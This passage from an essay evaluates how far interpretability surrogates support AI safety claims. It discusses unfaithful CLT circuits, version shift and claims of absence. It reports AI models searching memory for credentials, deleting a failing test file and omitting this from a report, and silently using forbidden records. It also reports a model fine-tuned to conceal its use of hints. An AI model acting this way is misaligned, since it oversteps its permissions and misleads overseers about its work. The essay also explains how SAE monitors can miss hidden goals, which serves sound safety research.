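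For the largest CLT, the similarity one layer later was around 0.6 to 0.8 across different layers and kinds of change, so the 0.8 is at the upper end. The researchers think changing an earlier feature comes closest to what happens in ordinary runs. A random direction may be one the network hardly uses, and the encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

The gap between the local replacement model's response to a change and the original network's grows over further layers. The direction of the replacement model's response becomes less accurate gradually, but its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization factors are a cause. If a change doubles the length of an activation vector, the original network divides by the new length, while the local replacement model still divides by the old one and passes on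 a vector twice as long as the original network's. If they are right, part of the gap comes from freezing these factors and would remain even with perfect transcoders.

As the cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) grew from 300,000 to 10 million features, reconstruction error fell and top-1 agreement rose, but their responses to a change didn't match the original model's any better. The direction of the responses matched slightly less well, if anything, and errors in their size got worse. Per-layer transcoders matched direction about as well as CLTs. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but it then grew slightly faster.

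These results are compatible with the 0.72 correlation between influence in the graph and the effects of ablation, because rankings can correlate even when estimates of the effects' sizes are far off. But they mean that an untested claim about an early feature's effect many layers later deserves less confidence than one about its effect on the next layer.

### A two-step computation that a CLT rebuilds in one

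Ameisen and colleagues hoped that requiring a CLT to match every layer, not only the final output, would keep its mechanism close to the network's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a case in which this requirement did not keep the mechanisms close.

The researchers built a small network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), so they knew its mechanism. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons:

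e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Neuron e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and f is 1 in the opposite case, so one of them is on exactly when a XOR b is true. Neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If both XORs are true, the four neurons add up to 2 and i is 1. Otherwise they add up to at most 1 and i is 0.

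The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each activate on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the correct values for both layers. The other four adjust the intermediate values when one of the XORs is false. Per-layer transcoders, whose features can't write to later layers, kept the second step and computed it from e, f, g and h.

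An attribution graph drawn from this CLT would have perfect replacement and completeness scores, because its error nodes would all be zero. But it would be wrong about how the network computes i from the inputs. Intervening to set e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer receives them would make i 0 for every input in the original network, but it wouldn't change i in the CLT, which computes i directly from a, b, c and d.

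### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

A simplified lookup table makes the incentive easy to calculate. For each of the 12 inputs with at least one true XOR, make a first-layer feature

ReLU(s · x − 3)

where x is the input and s is the pattern that the feature should recognize. The product s · x is 4 for an exact match and at most 2 otherwise, so each feature is on for one input only. Let each feature write the correct values for both layers. The table below compares this with a two-step surrogate that has one feature for each of the network's neurons:

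| Input | Number of inputs | Active features, two steps | Active features, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both XORs true | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| One XOR true | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither XOR true | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all inputs | 16 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Both versions reconstruct the network perfectly, so training that penalizes active features prefers the one-step version. (The trained CLT's eight features are a different table, since the researchers also standardized the activations.)

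Ameisen and colleagues' penalty also depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined together, so it penalizes one feature that writes to several layers less than separate features that each write to one. For example, a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joint length of √9, or 3, while nine separate features would have lengths adding up to 9. The tanh function further reduces the penalty on long vectors. A top-k CLT has no such penalty, so once a feature is active, it can write to more layers without being penalized.

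The researchers suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer instead. That would narrow the shortcut's advantage in the simplified table but not remove it. When both XORs are true, the single feature writes two values of 1 to the first layer and one to the second, so its total is √2 + 1, or about 2.4, compared with 3 for the three separate features. The researchers haven't tested the change themselves. One practitioner who tried it on Qwen 3 reported little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

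A table of 16 cases is easy to learn, but one for 40 true-or-false inputs would need about a trillion entries. So on most text, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can't list every case and has to represent some intermediate steps. It can still memorize text that recurs word for word, much as Olah's toy transcoder memorized a repeated input.

### Signs of the same bias in language models

If CLTs take this shortcut in language models, their early layers should have unusually many active features. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 using the same data, both averaging about 12 to 15 active features per layer. The CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as its later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers, so the imbalance doesn't seem to come from GPT-2's activations.

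They also compared graphs from two existing surrogates of Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. When they added up the positive influences layer by layer, the per-layer transcoders' total grew steadily with depth, while nearly all of the CLT's total came from the first two layers. This evidence is weaker because different groups trained the two surrogates, and because a CLT feature that legitimately represents information the network carries through many layers also counts towards the layer where it starts.

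The pattern was milder in *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base. The method fixes the total number of active features per token at 360 and lets training distribute them over the 36 layers. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct and received the most features, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8, more than its low error would suggest, and the last layer received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute both results to early features being able to write to later layers with little penalty. So the extreme concentration in GPT-2's first layer isn't universal, though the bias behind it also seems to be present in Qwen.

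The usual scores don't penalize this bias. Zhuo and colleagues' method gave higher replacement and completeness scores than using a fixed number of features per layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally have better replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with the same number of parameters. Those gains may be real improvements, but the Boolean CLT would also have had perfect scores. Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original network.

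### Two explanations of one licence

The MIT licence, a short text attached to a lot of software, lets people "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" copies. Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. It could have memorized the sentence, or it could be using general knowledge of grammar, since the other items in the list are also present-tense verbs.

In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of features combine at the word "or" to produce "sell". One group promotes any form of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. On this account, Gemma uses its ordinary grammar, and memorization adds a correction.

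The CLT's graph also has a feature for saying "sell" and another active at the commas in the list. Both connect mainly to features in the first two layers that identify single tokens or are always active. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features. Someone who saw only this graph would conclude that Gemma recites the licence from memory.

To see whether the present-tense features correspond to anything general, the researchers had a language model write 20 texts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the texts with lists and none of the others. Moderate steering against the features changed Gemma's prediction from "sell" to "selling". It had a similar effect when the text was a licence the researchers had made up, which Gemma can't have memorized.

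This is good evidence that Gemma has a direction that controls the tense of a verb in a list, and that the CLT lacks a feature for it. It is less certain that Gemma normally relies on that direction to complete the licence, because steering can work through a route the network doesn't usually take. The researchers acknowledge that Gemma may look the answer up, in which case the CLT would be right and the per-layer transcoders would show a step that Gemma doesn't take. The CLT may also lack this one feature for reasons unrelated to any general bias. The disagreement still shows that at least one of two respectable surrogates gives a wrong or seriously incomplete account of this prompt, and nothing in either graph indicates the problem.

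Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests a CLT on a task that an earlier study had already examined. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible end date. They found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's CLT also has features that promote larger numbers, but the most influential of them responds little to the starting year and can promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Another contributes only when the starting year is between 06 and 14, and a third only when it is 11. One influential feature promotes small numbers, which are usually wrong.

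The features look more like a collection of special cases than the neurons did. The method probably explains part of the difference. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, with the year 1711, so some were bound to be specific to numbers near 11. The earlier study combined results from many prompts.

### Whether the difference matters

Some people care about a surrogate's mechanism only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The simplified lookup table makes such errors. For example, the value a = 2 never occurred in training. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the original Boolean network gives e = 2 and i = 1. The lookup table also gives e = 2, but it gives i = 0 because no feature for a fully true expression reaches its threshold.

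Different mechanisms can also produce the same output on every input, as two sorting programs with different algorithms do. This doesn't matter for a claim about what a network will output, because a rater could ask for tests on new inputs and ignore the mechanism. But many safety claims are about the steps themselves, such as whether a model works out that it is being tested before it decides how to behave. Two surrogates with identical outputs can support opposite conclusions about those steps.

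Good agreement on familiar inputs is also weak evidence of agreement in the cases that matter most. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines circuits made from a subset of a network's own parts. In one task, where the model picks the right name to complete a sentence, a circuit agreed with the model on 98.7% of the cases the model got right but reproduced only 9.3% of its errors. When the researchers gave errors half the weight in choosing the circuit, the chosen circuit reproduced 37.0% of the errors, but agreement on correct answers fell to 91.0%. These circuits contain no transcoders, so the percentages don't apply to transcoders, but a transcoder tested mostly on correct answers could have the same weakness.

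A second defence is that readers often want steps merged. In many language models the residual stream grows through the layers, so information has to grow with it or later additions drown it out. Several layers may then only amplify the same signal, as in the chain of Copenhagen features. A single CLT feature is easier to read than such a chain. It is also less fragile, because a per-layer chain breaks if one layer's transcoder lacks the feature, and researchers then can't trace the path any further back.

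This is a good defence of merging repeated steps, but not of merging different ones. In the Boolean network, the second layer computes something new from the first layer's output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* proposes distinguishing the two cases by blocking what one layer passes to the next in the original network. The behaviour should survive if the layers only reinforce the same feature. If the later layer depends on an intermediate result, the behaviour should break, and a surrogate that merged the layers has left out a real step.

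### Which claims lose the most

Training favours surrogates that skip steps, so a step's absence from a cross-layer transcoder graph is weak evidence that the network does without it, even if the reconstruction is perfect. The evidence is therefore most damaging to claims that rest on this kind of absence, such as "Gemma recites the licence without using grammar" or, hypothetically, "the model answers without considering whether this is a test". Claims about how many steps there are, or in which layer one happens, are almost as vulnerable. A graph from per-layer transcoders is a useful check on such claims, though per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too.

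Claims about influence need much less discounting. The one-step Boolean CLT correctly shows that all four inputs affect the answer, and both graphs of the licence indicate that Gemma has features for saying "sell". If researchers have changed a direction in the original network and seen the output change, that finding holds even if the surrogate is wrong about the steps in between.

The presence of an intermediate step in a CLT graph is somewhat stronger evidence than its absence. The sparsity penalty favors connecting Dallas directly to Austin, yet the graph for Haiku shows Texas in between. This bias can't have produced the Texas step, although other faults in a surrogate can still add steps that the network doesn't take.

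## Whether a surrogate covers the inputs and the model version that a safety claim concerns

Researchers train SAEs and transcoders on large samples of ordinary text, but a safety claim may concern very rare text, such as a new kind of attack. The claim also concerns the deployed network, which may have had further training since researchers fitted the surrogate. By GRADE's logic, either mismatch lowers a rating only if there is reason to think it would change the result. There is now some evidence about when these mismatches change results obtained with surrogates.

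### Inputs unlike the training text

Error nodes hid why Haiku refused the scrambled request for malware, which a safety argument would have to explain. Haiku may have detected the request for malware, or it may refuse any text that looks this strange. In the second case, an attacker might succeed with a less scrambled request.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) tests how much the training text matters by training SAEs only on medical text. The training data were activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models on about 195,000 medical questions, mostly from exams. On medical text, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than Google's general-purpose SAEs of the same size. Their features were also more specific, including "infectious mononucleosis" and "taste sensations", while examples from a general SAE included the word "often" and forms of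 the verb "get".

A linear function of the activations predicted more of the general SAEs' error than of the medical SAEs' error. This suggests that the general SAEs missed medical features they could have learned if they hadn't used capacity on other topics. But some of the medical SAEs' advantage may have nothing to do with medicine, because the researchers put all the questions into a similar format, which is easy for an SAE to learn.

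A moderate loss of variance would be tolerable if it were spread evenly over all concepts, but it may fall more heavily on some than on others. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on general text had no features for refusal, while SAEs trained on chats did. Someone who used the general-text SAEs to study how a chat model refuses requests would have missed the main concept.

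An SAE trained on general text can still reconstruct activations well on narrower tasks. *SAEPO* (2026) uses an SAE trained on educational web pages to guide the further training of a small Qwen model on maths and code. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the real activations on both tasks. But educational web pages probably contain plenty of maths and code and few scrambled requests for malware, so the SAE may reconstruct activations on such requests less accurately.

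Researchers could train a surrogate on known attacks. This wouldn't help with attacks that nobody has thought of, and a surrogate specialized in one kind of text would probably do worse on others.

### A surrogate trained on an earlier version

Developers usually train a language model on general text, then train it further to follow instructions, reason or refuse harmful requests. They may also compress it before release. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that companies often build on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. These companies therefore can't assume they are still using the version they assessed. Training a new surrogate for every version is expensive, so researchers have tested whether they can keep using an old one.

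*SAEPO* compares the Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies a model that generates text by diffusion, before and after instruction tuning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies Google's SAE for Gemma 3 1B to copies of the model with some weights set to zero.

| Source | Change to the model | How the old SAE did |
|---|---|---|
| *SAEPO* | Reinforcement learning on maths or code | 94.3–97.1% of the 1,000 most often active features stayed in the top 1,000 |
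| *DLM-Scope* | Instruction tuning | Nearly as well as a new SAE at five of six layers, but not at the deepest |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Half the weights removed by a method called Wanda | Variance unexplained rose from 1.1% to 2.4% |
| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Half the weights removed by size alone | Variance unexplained rose from 1.1% to 7.7% |

These results are encouraging for everyday use. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* concludes that people who prune a model moderately with Wanda can keep using their existing SAEs. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) found that an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B did almost as well on a pruned copy of the model as a new SAE trained on that copy.

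These results are less reassuring for safety claims. *SAEPO* counts only the most frequently active features, which would not include a feature for a rare, dangerous behaviour either before or after training. When researchers pruned Gemma by size alone, the average number of active features per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5. Someone relying on a particular feature as a warning sign might get no warning because the feature no longer activates.

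A feature can also stay active while its effect on the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which made it hard to explain changes in the model's behaviour by features becoming more or less active. A steering result from an earlier version of a model may therefore not hold for the final version, even if the SAE still reconstructs the final version's activations well.

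*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses old SAEs for a different purpose, to measure how training changed a model. Since the SAE stays fixed, the paper reasons, any change in its features on the same text must come from the model. That is correct, but a model can also change without changing any of the features. Suppose fine-tuning moves an activation from x to x + δ. A feature with encoder vector e reads the change as

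e · δ

If this is zero for every active feature, and δ is too small to switch on any other feature, the SAE's output x̂ stays exactly the same. The error goes from x − x̂ to

x − x̂ + δ

All of the change is then in the SAE's error, the part it doesn't explain, so anyone who uses an old surrogate on a new model version should check the error as well as the features.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing out plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hints. The fine-tuned model got 98% of answers right with hints and 38% without. They then applied cross-layer transcoders that Google had trained on the original Gemma, and looked for places where the transcoders no longer reconstructed the activations well. The new computation was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were never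 active in the original model were active in the fine-tuned model on every prompt tested, which makes them candidates for part of the hidden mechanism.

The transcoders showed that the model had changed, and roughly where. They couldn't separate the use of hints from harmless changes in how the model formats its answers, because only about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints. Singhal and Kumar found that the changes were almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model has learned to conceal and isn't reasoning about the hint. But if most of the change has nothing to do with hints, the correlation would be high however the model used them. Singhal and Kumar also knew what they had trained the model to hide, which developers checking a real model wouldn't.

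Another option is to train a new surrogate only for the difference between two versions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for a maths model and a version trained further to reason at length. In effect, a small transcoder at each layer learns a correction:

MLP of the new version ≈ MLP of the old version + transcoder

With an average of 10 or fewer active features per layer on each token, the corrected model predicted the new version's output much better than the old version did. Researchers can use it to see what changed in the MLPs, but not what changed in the attention layers. The transcoders were also trained on text from a different reasoning model than the one whose text was used to train the new version, so the inputs still differ somewhat.

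When a model's version changes, a rater could ask whether the change affects what the finding depends on, as the WHO panel did with the antibody trials after omicron. For example, training a model to refuse more requests gives good reason to doubt an older finding about refusal, while extra training in arithmetic gives little reason to doubt an older finding about how the model translates French.

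### What frozen attention leaves out

Even a surrogate trained on the right text and the right model version can miss a step that happens in the attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a short text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and Haiku continued with "Sally". The attribution graph shows that this comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why Haiku attended to that word. In simple models, attention layers pick out such a word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". The graph can't show this step because it takes the attention patterns as given.

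The 1945 question has the same problem. In a separate investigation, the researchers found three features that seem to mark the correct option and showed by intervening on them that they matter, but how attention uses these features is still partly a guess.

Explaining attention in terms of features is difficult because a score depends on two tokens at once. For one attention head, the score between tokens s and t is, up to scaling,

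x_s · W x_t

where x_s and x_t are the activations and W is a matrix the network has learned. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over every pair of features, one from each token. With about 100 active features per token, that makes 10,000 terms for one pair of tokens in one head, and the decision may be spread over several heads. Ameisen and colleagues list this as one of the most important problems to solve.

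The graph's scores don't measure this gap. Error nodes cover only what the transcoders failed to reconstruct in the MLPs, so a graph could have perfect replacement and completeness scores and still leave out the decisive step. Suppose someone claims that a model doesn't check whether it is being tested. Noticing a sign of a test earlier in the text probably depends at least partly on attention, so a graph that shows no such check would be weak evidence for the claim. Frozen attention matters much less for claims about what the model does with information once it has reached a token.

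### Finding a mechanism and failing to find one

Unexplained activity damages a claim that a mechanism is absent much more than a claim that one is present. The gap works in one direction, as patients' switching did in the sunitinib trials, because it can hide a mechanism but can't produce one. (A surrogate can invent mechanisms in other ways, so a claim of presence still needs interventions on the deployed network.)

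Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described the problem with claims of absence early on, in *Safety Cases* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues considered which arguments AI developers could make. In one, developers decode a model's internal computations and conclude that it isn't planning anything dangerous, such as making a bioweapon.

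They thought this argument could be strong in principle but hard to make strong in practice. It requires that no dangerous reasoning happens anywhere in the model, and the tools may be too coarse to detect it. A model might also reason about a weapon indirectly, without activating anything the developers are watching. In March 2024 they judged that the tools gave only a "hazy understanding" of a model's thinking. The tools have improved since then, but the difficulty remains.

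O'Neill and colleagues recount that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. Anyone who relied on that SAE to find out which boroughs Claude knew would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know the rest.

Failing to find something is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the chance, before the search, that a model has some dangerous mechanism, and s the chance that the search would find it if it were there. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the mechanism exists is

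p(1 − s) ÷ (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%. If s were 60%, as for the boroughs, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 4%. If s were 95%, it would fall to about 0.6%. For a mechanism that lies entirely in the error nodes, s is close to zero and the chance stays at about 10%. These numbers are only illustrations, but the remaining chance depends on s, so developers need an estimate of s before they can claim that something is absent. The estimate has to come from the kinds of inputs and the model version that the claim concerns.

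Clymer and colleagues proposed a way to test this. Evaluators train one model to misbehave on a narrow set of inputs and another to behave well on all inputs. The developers then have to tell which is which from the models' internals, using only inputs on which both behave the same. Repeating this with many pairs would give an estimate of s. Clymer and colleagues rate such tests as only moderately strong evidence, because a model trained to misbehave may not resemble one that came to misbehave on its own.

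### What developers conclude from SAE features

Developers do make claims about absence. For example, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals". The assessment used interpretability, simulated scenarios and monitoring of how people used the model. It found no evidence of such goals, which is a weaker claim than the heading makes.

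According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a single layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, using one snapshot from post-training. Researchers then studied several early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the behaviours described may not be typical of the final one. A single finding can therefore involve up to three versions of the model: the snapshot used to train the SAE, the version studied and the final version.

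Most of the findings are that features related to unsafe or forbidden actions were often active when the model broke rules or took risks. In one session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's memory for them, while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off. When the researchers steered this feature down, the model did the task by ordinary means. Steering it up also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. This is direct evidence that the feature's direction affects behaviour in the version they tested. It also shows the limits of the label, since someone who knew only the feature's name might have expected steering it up to make the model take more risks.

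In two other episodes, the researchers had to interpret the absence of a feature. In the first, the model was told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and didn't mention the deletion in its report. A second tool, a language model trained to describe activations in words, indicated that on roughly 10% of the tokens the model was thinking about how it would be graded. The researchers found no SAE feature for this. Anthropic is inclined to trust the second tool and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

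That conclusion is reasonable, though the second tool can invent details and the researchers didn't test whether thoughts about grading affected what the model did. If the tool was right, someone with only the SAE would have wrongly concluded that the model wasn't thinking about grading.

In the second episode, the model had been told not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without saying so. No concerning features were active while it wrote the search, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident. Anthropic therefore treats the absence of a feature here as evidence about the model, although it attributed the absence of a feature in the first episode to the SAE.

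The difference has some justification. Once the answer appeared, features related to cheating became strongly active, so the SAE could detect at least some relevant concepts in this session. But planning to find a forbidden answer may involve different features from realizing that one has seen it. The conclusion would be much stronger if the researchers could show that the SAE's features were active while the model was broadening a search on purpose.

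## How many levels to take off, worked on three claims

The ratings below illustrate how GRADE's logic might apply to surrogates. Neither the GRADE Working Group nor the interpretability researchers discussed so far have proposed them, and another rater could reasonably choose different levels.

### Bias or indirectness

A rater first has to decide whether a surrogate's error counts as risk of bias or as indirectness. Brozek and colleagues put a model's credibility, including its structure, under risk of bias and its fit to the question under indirectness. A transcoder that reaches the right output by the wrong steps would then have a risk of bias, and one trained on the wrong texts would be indirect. But in their glossary, a model's directness also depends on how well its structure reflects the situation of interest, so wrong steps would fit under either heading.

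This overlap makes it easy to discount one flaw twice. Suppose a claim about Haiku starts at high certainty and rests on a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that leaves a fifth of the activations unexplained. A rater takes off one level for risk of bias, because the CLT reconstructs Haiku poorly, and another for indirectness, because the CLT isn't Haiku. The claim drops to low, so the rater writes that it "may" be true. But both objections describe the same flaw, since neither would apply if the CLT imitated Haiku perfectly. Taking off one level for that flaw would leave the claim at moderate, or "probably" true.

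GRADE has official guidance on this. Brignardello-Petersen, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *GRADE approach to rate the certainty from a network meta-analysis*, tell raters not to take off two levels when their concerns under two headings overlap enough. In *Association of Lower-Limb Asymmetry with Falls, Physical Performance and Frailty*, reviewers followed a similar rule. They accounted for the weaknesses of observational studies in the low starting level and under risk of bias, and took nothing more off for them elsewhere. (Using both of those places might already count some weaknesses twice.)

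A second deduction is fair when it reflects new information. Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues discuss a comparison of placebo with misoprostol, a drug that protects the stomach. Direct trials found fewer serious stomach and bowel events with placebo (odds ratio 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.91), and this evidence had already lost a level for risk of bias. Indirect comparisons, made through other treatments, gave an estimate in the opposite direction (1.98, 0.58 to 6.76). Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues would take another level off the combined estimate, because people would trust it more if the two sources agreed. By the same reasoning, when a CLT and per-layer transcoders explain one prompt differently, as they did with the MIT licence, the disagreement can justify taking off a level in addition to the deduction for using a surrogate.

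The ratings below count the gap between a surrogate and its original network as indirectness, and problems with how researchers ran their tests as risk of bias. This departs from the main text of Brozek and colleagues, but it separates what researchers studied from how they studied it. To check for double counting, a rater can ask whether fixing one flaw would also remove the other.

### A different patient or a different measurement

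The deduction depends on which medical case a surrogate resembles. Raters would usually take nothing off if a transcoder is like a different group of patients, but they would take off one or two levels if it is like a surrogate outcome.

A replacement model resembles a substitute patient in that researchers can experiment on it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* describes causal tests in which researchers switched features off or amplified them in the replacement model. But two groups of patients already share a biology, whereas a transcoder starts from random values and comes to resemble an MLP only in the ways that training rewards. This is closer to how doctors come to rely on a surrogate outcome. They notice that a measurement goes along with an outcome, but still have to find out whether a treatment that changes the measurement also changes the outcome.

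*Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making*, by Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues, describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate outcome. The table pairs each level with a rough counterpart for transcoders that does not come from their report.

| Evidence for a surrogate outcome | Counterpart for a transcoder |
|---|---|
| A plausible biological link | A reason to expect the transcoder to learn the network's own features |
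| The measurement and the outcome go together in patients | Low reconstruction error and similar predictions |
| Across randomised trials, effects on the measurement predict effects on the outcome | Effects of interventions on the surrogate predict their effects on the network |

Bujkiewicz and colleagues consider the evidence in the last row arguably the most important for decisions. Much of the evidence reported for transcoders belongs in the middle row. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski write that perturbing a replacement model should have the same effect as perturbing the original, but they measure replacement by KL divergence and top-1 agreement, neither of which involves a perturbation. Their comparison of Jacobians comes closer to testing this.

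Some transcoder findings can lose fewer than two levels, even if we treat the transcoder as a surrogate outcome. Guyatt and colleagues note that a drug's side effects are probably similar whatever illness it treats, though its benefits may not be, so raters may take off one level or none when they apply evidence of harm to a new disease. Similarly, a finding that some concept influences a network's answer is more likely to carry over from the surrogate to the network than a finding about the exact steps the network takes.

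### The three ratings

All three claims start at high certainty. GRADE's reason for starting observational studies at low certainty doesn't apply here, because interpretability researchers can compute exactly what happened in the model they examined. The main doubt is whether their findings also hold for the original network. Starting the claims at low certainty and then taking off levels for the surrogate would count that doubt twice.

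A rater also has to specify what is being rated, which *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (2025) has raters do by choosing a threshold or range as the target. "Texas features contribute to the answer" and "Texas features account for more than half of the influence on the answer" are different targets, and the evidence could be much better for one than for the other. The ratings here are for any contribution, however small.

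**Haiku uses a Texas step to name the capital of the state containing Dallas.** The main evidence is that Haiku answered "Sacramento" when researchers replaced its Texas directions with California ones. This evidence loses no levels for indirectness because the researchers made the change in Haiku itself. It loses one level for risk of bias because they usually tuned such interventions for a large effect, which may come through a route that Haiku doesn't normally use. The rating is therefore moderate, and the claim becomes that Haiku "probably" uses the step. The weaker claim that these directions can change which capital Haiku names would keep a high rating.

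**A model refuses a request in three steps.** In this invented case, a CLT graph shows the model recognizing a chemical, recalling that it can serve as a nerve agent, and then refusing. Nobody has intervened on the network. The claim loses two levels for indirectness, which leaves it rated low, because CLTs tend to merge or skip steps and because their responses to a change diverge from the network's over several layers. High reconstruction error wouldn't lower the rating by a third level, since it is part of the same gap between the CLT and the network, but a per-layer graph showing a different route would. For the narrower claim that the chemical's danger influences the refusal, taking off one level might be enough. An intervention on the replacement model alone, as in the agent-memory tests, wouldn't raise either rating much.

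**A model has no hidden goal of avoiding shutdown.** Suppose developers infer this because SAE features for deception and self-preservation stayed inactive in a thousand test conversations. The rating drops two levels because the SAE may have no feature for the goal, and another because the conversations may not include the situations in which the model would act on it. These flaws count separately because fixing one wouldn't fix the other, so the final rating is very low. Developers could raise it by planting goals in test models and measuring how often their search finds them.

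The people who hold the four views haven't rated these claims, but their arguments suggest what they would do:

| View | Texas step, tested in Haiku | Three-step refusal, untested graph | No hidden goal, inactive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount every surrogate finding | Lift most of the discount, though the features still come from a transcoder | Keep the discount, because nobody has shown that the steps match | Keep the discount, because the SAE may have missed the goal |
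| Trust tests on the original network | No discount | Treat as a hypothesis until someone tests it | Treat as a hypothesis that no single test can confirm |
| Study neurons instead | No discount if the test also works on Haiku's neurons | Trace the refusal in neurons, and discount less where features match them | Search the neurons too, though a goal spread over many could escape |
| State assumptions | Name what could mislead, such as an unusual route | Name the assumption that the CLT keeps the network's steps | Name the assumption that the SAE has a feature for the goal |
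| Illustrative rating | Moderate | Low | Very low |

In practice, the views differ most over the untested graph. Someone who trusts only tests on the original network might give it no weight, whereas a rating of low still counts it as evidence. Guyatt and colleagues complain that guideline panels sometimes conclude there is no evidence when they have overlooked indirect evidence, and they consider even very low-certainty evidence a better basis for a decision than none. If a company had to decide tomorrow whether a model's refusals were robust, the graph would be worth consulting. The company could also use it to choose which interventions to try first.

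### Counting failed predictions

The two-level deduction for the refusal claim is a judgement, but a rater could base it on a measurement instead. Under GRADE, indirectness depends on how likely the result is to differ in the case of interest. For a surrogate, the closest measurement is how often its predictions fail when researchers make the same change in the original network. Nobody has established how reconstruction error relates to that failure rate.

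Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a definition that fits. Choose a range of inputs and a range of interventions, and draw one of each at random. Let Z be the disagreement between the simplified model and the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then

R = average of Z

fidelity = 1 − R

If each prediction either holds or fails, R is the failure rate. Medical researchers validate surrogate outcomes in a similar way. They can leave out one trial, use the others to predict the treatment's effect on patients in that trial, and compare the prediction with what happened.

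Here is an invented example. Researchers take 20 predictions from attribution graphs, each about how the output will change when they inhibit a group of features. They test them in the original network, and 15 hold. The success rate is 75%, but 20 tests are few. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of tests and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

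This gives an interval of about 53% to 89% for the share of predictions that hold, or a failure rate between 11% and 47%. A failure rate of 11% would be a reason to take off one level at most, while 47% would be a reason to take off two. If 150 out of 200 predictions held, the interval would narrow to 69% to 80%.

The formula assumes the tests are independent. Twenty predictions from one graph share features and errors, so they may hold or fail together, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. It also assumes the researchers fixed the number of tests in advance. If they keep checking the results and stop when the rate looks good, the interval is too narrow. Asiaee offers intervals that stay valid however often researchers look, but the simplest kind would run from about 25% to 100% after 20 tests. A more efficient version needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

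A success rate for single predictions also overstates how reliable a chain of steps is. If each of the three steps in the refusal graph had a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three would be right only 42% of the time. This is one reason to take two levels off the refusal claim even when the surrogate's single predictions are usually right.

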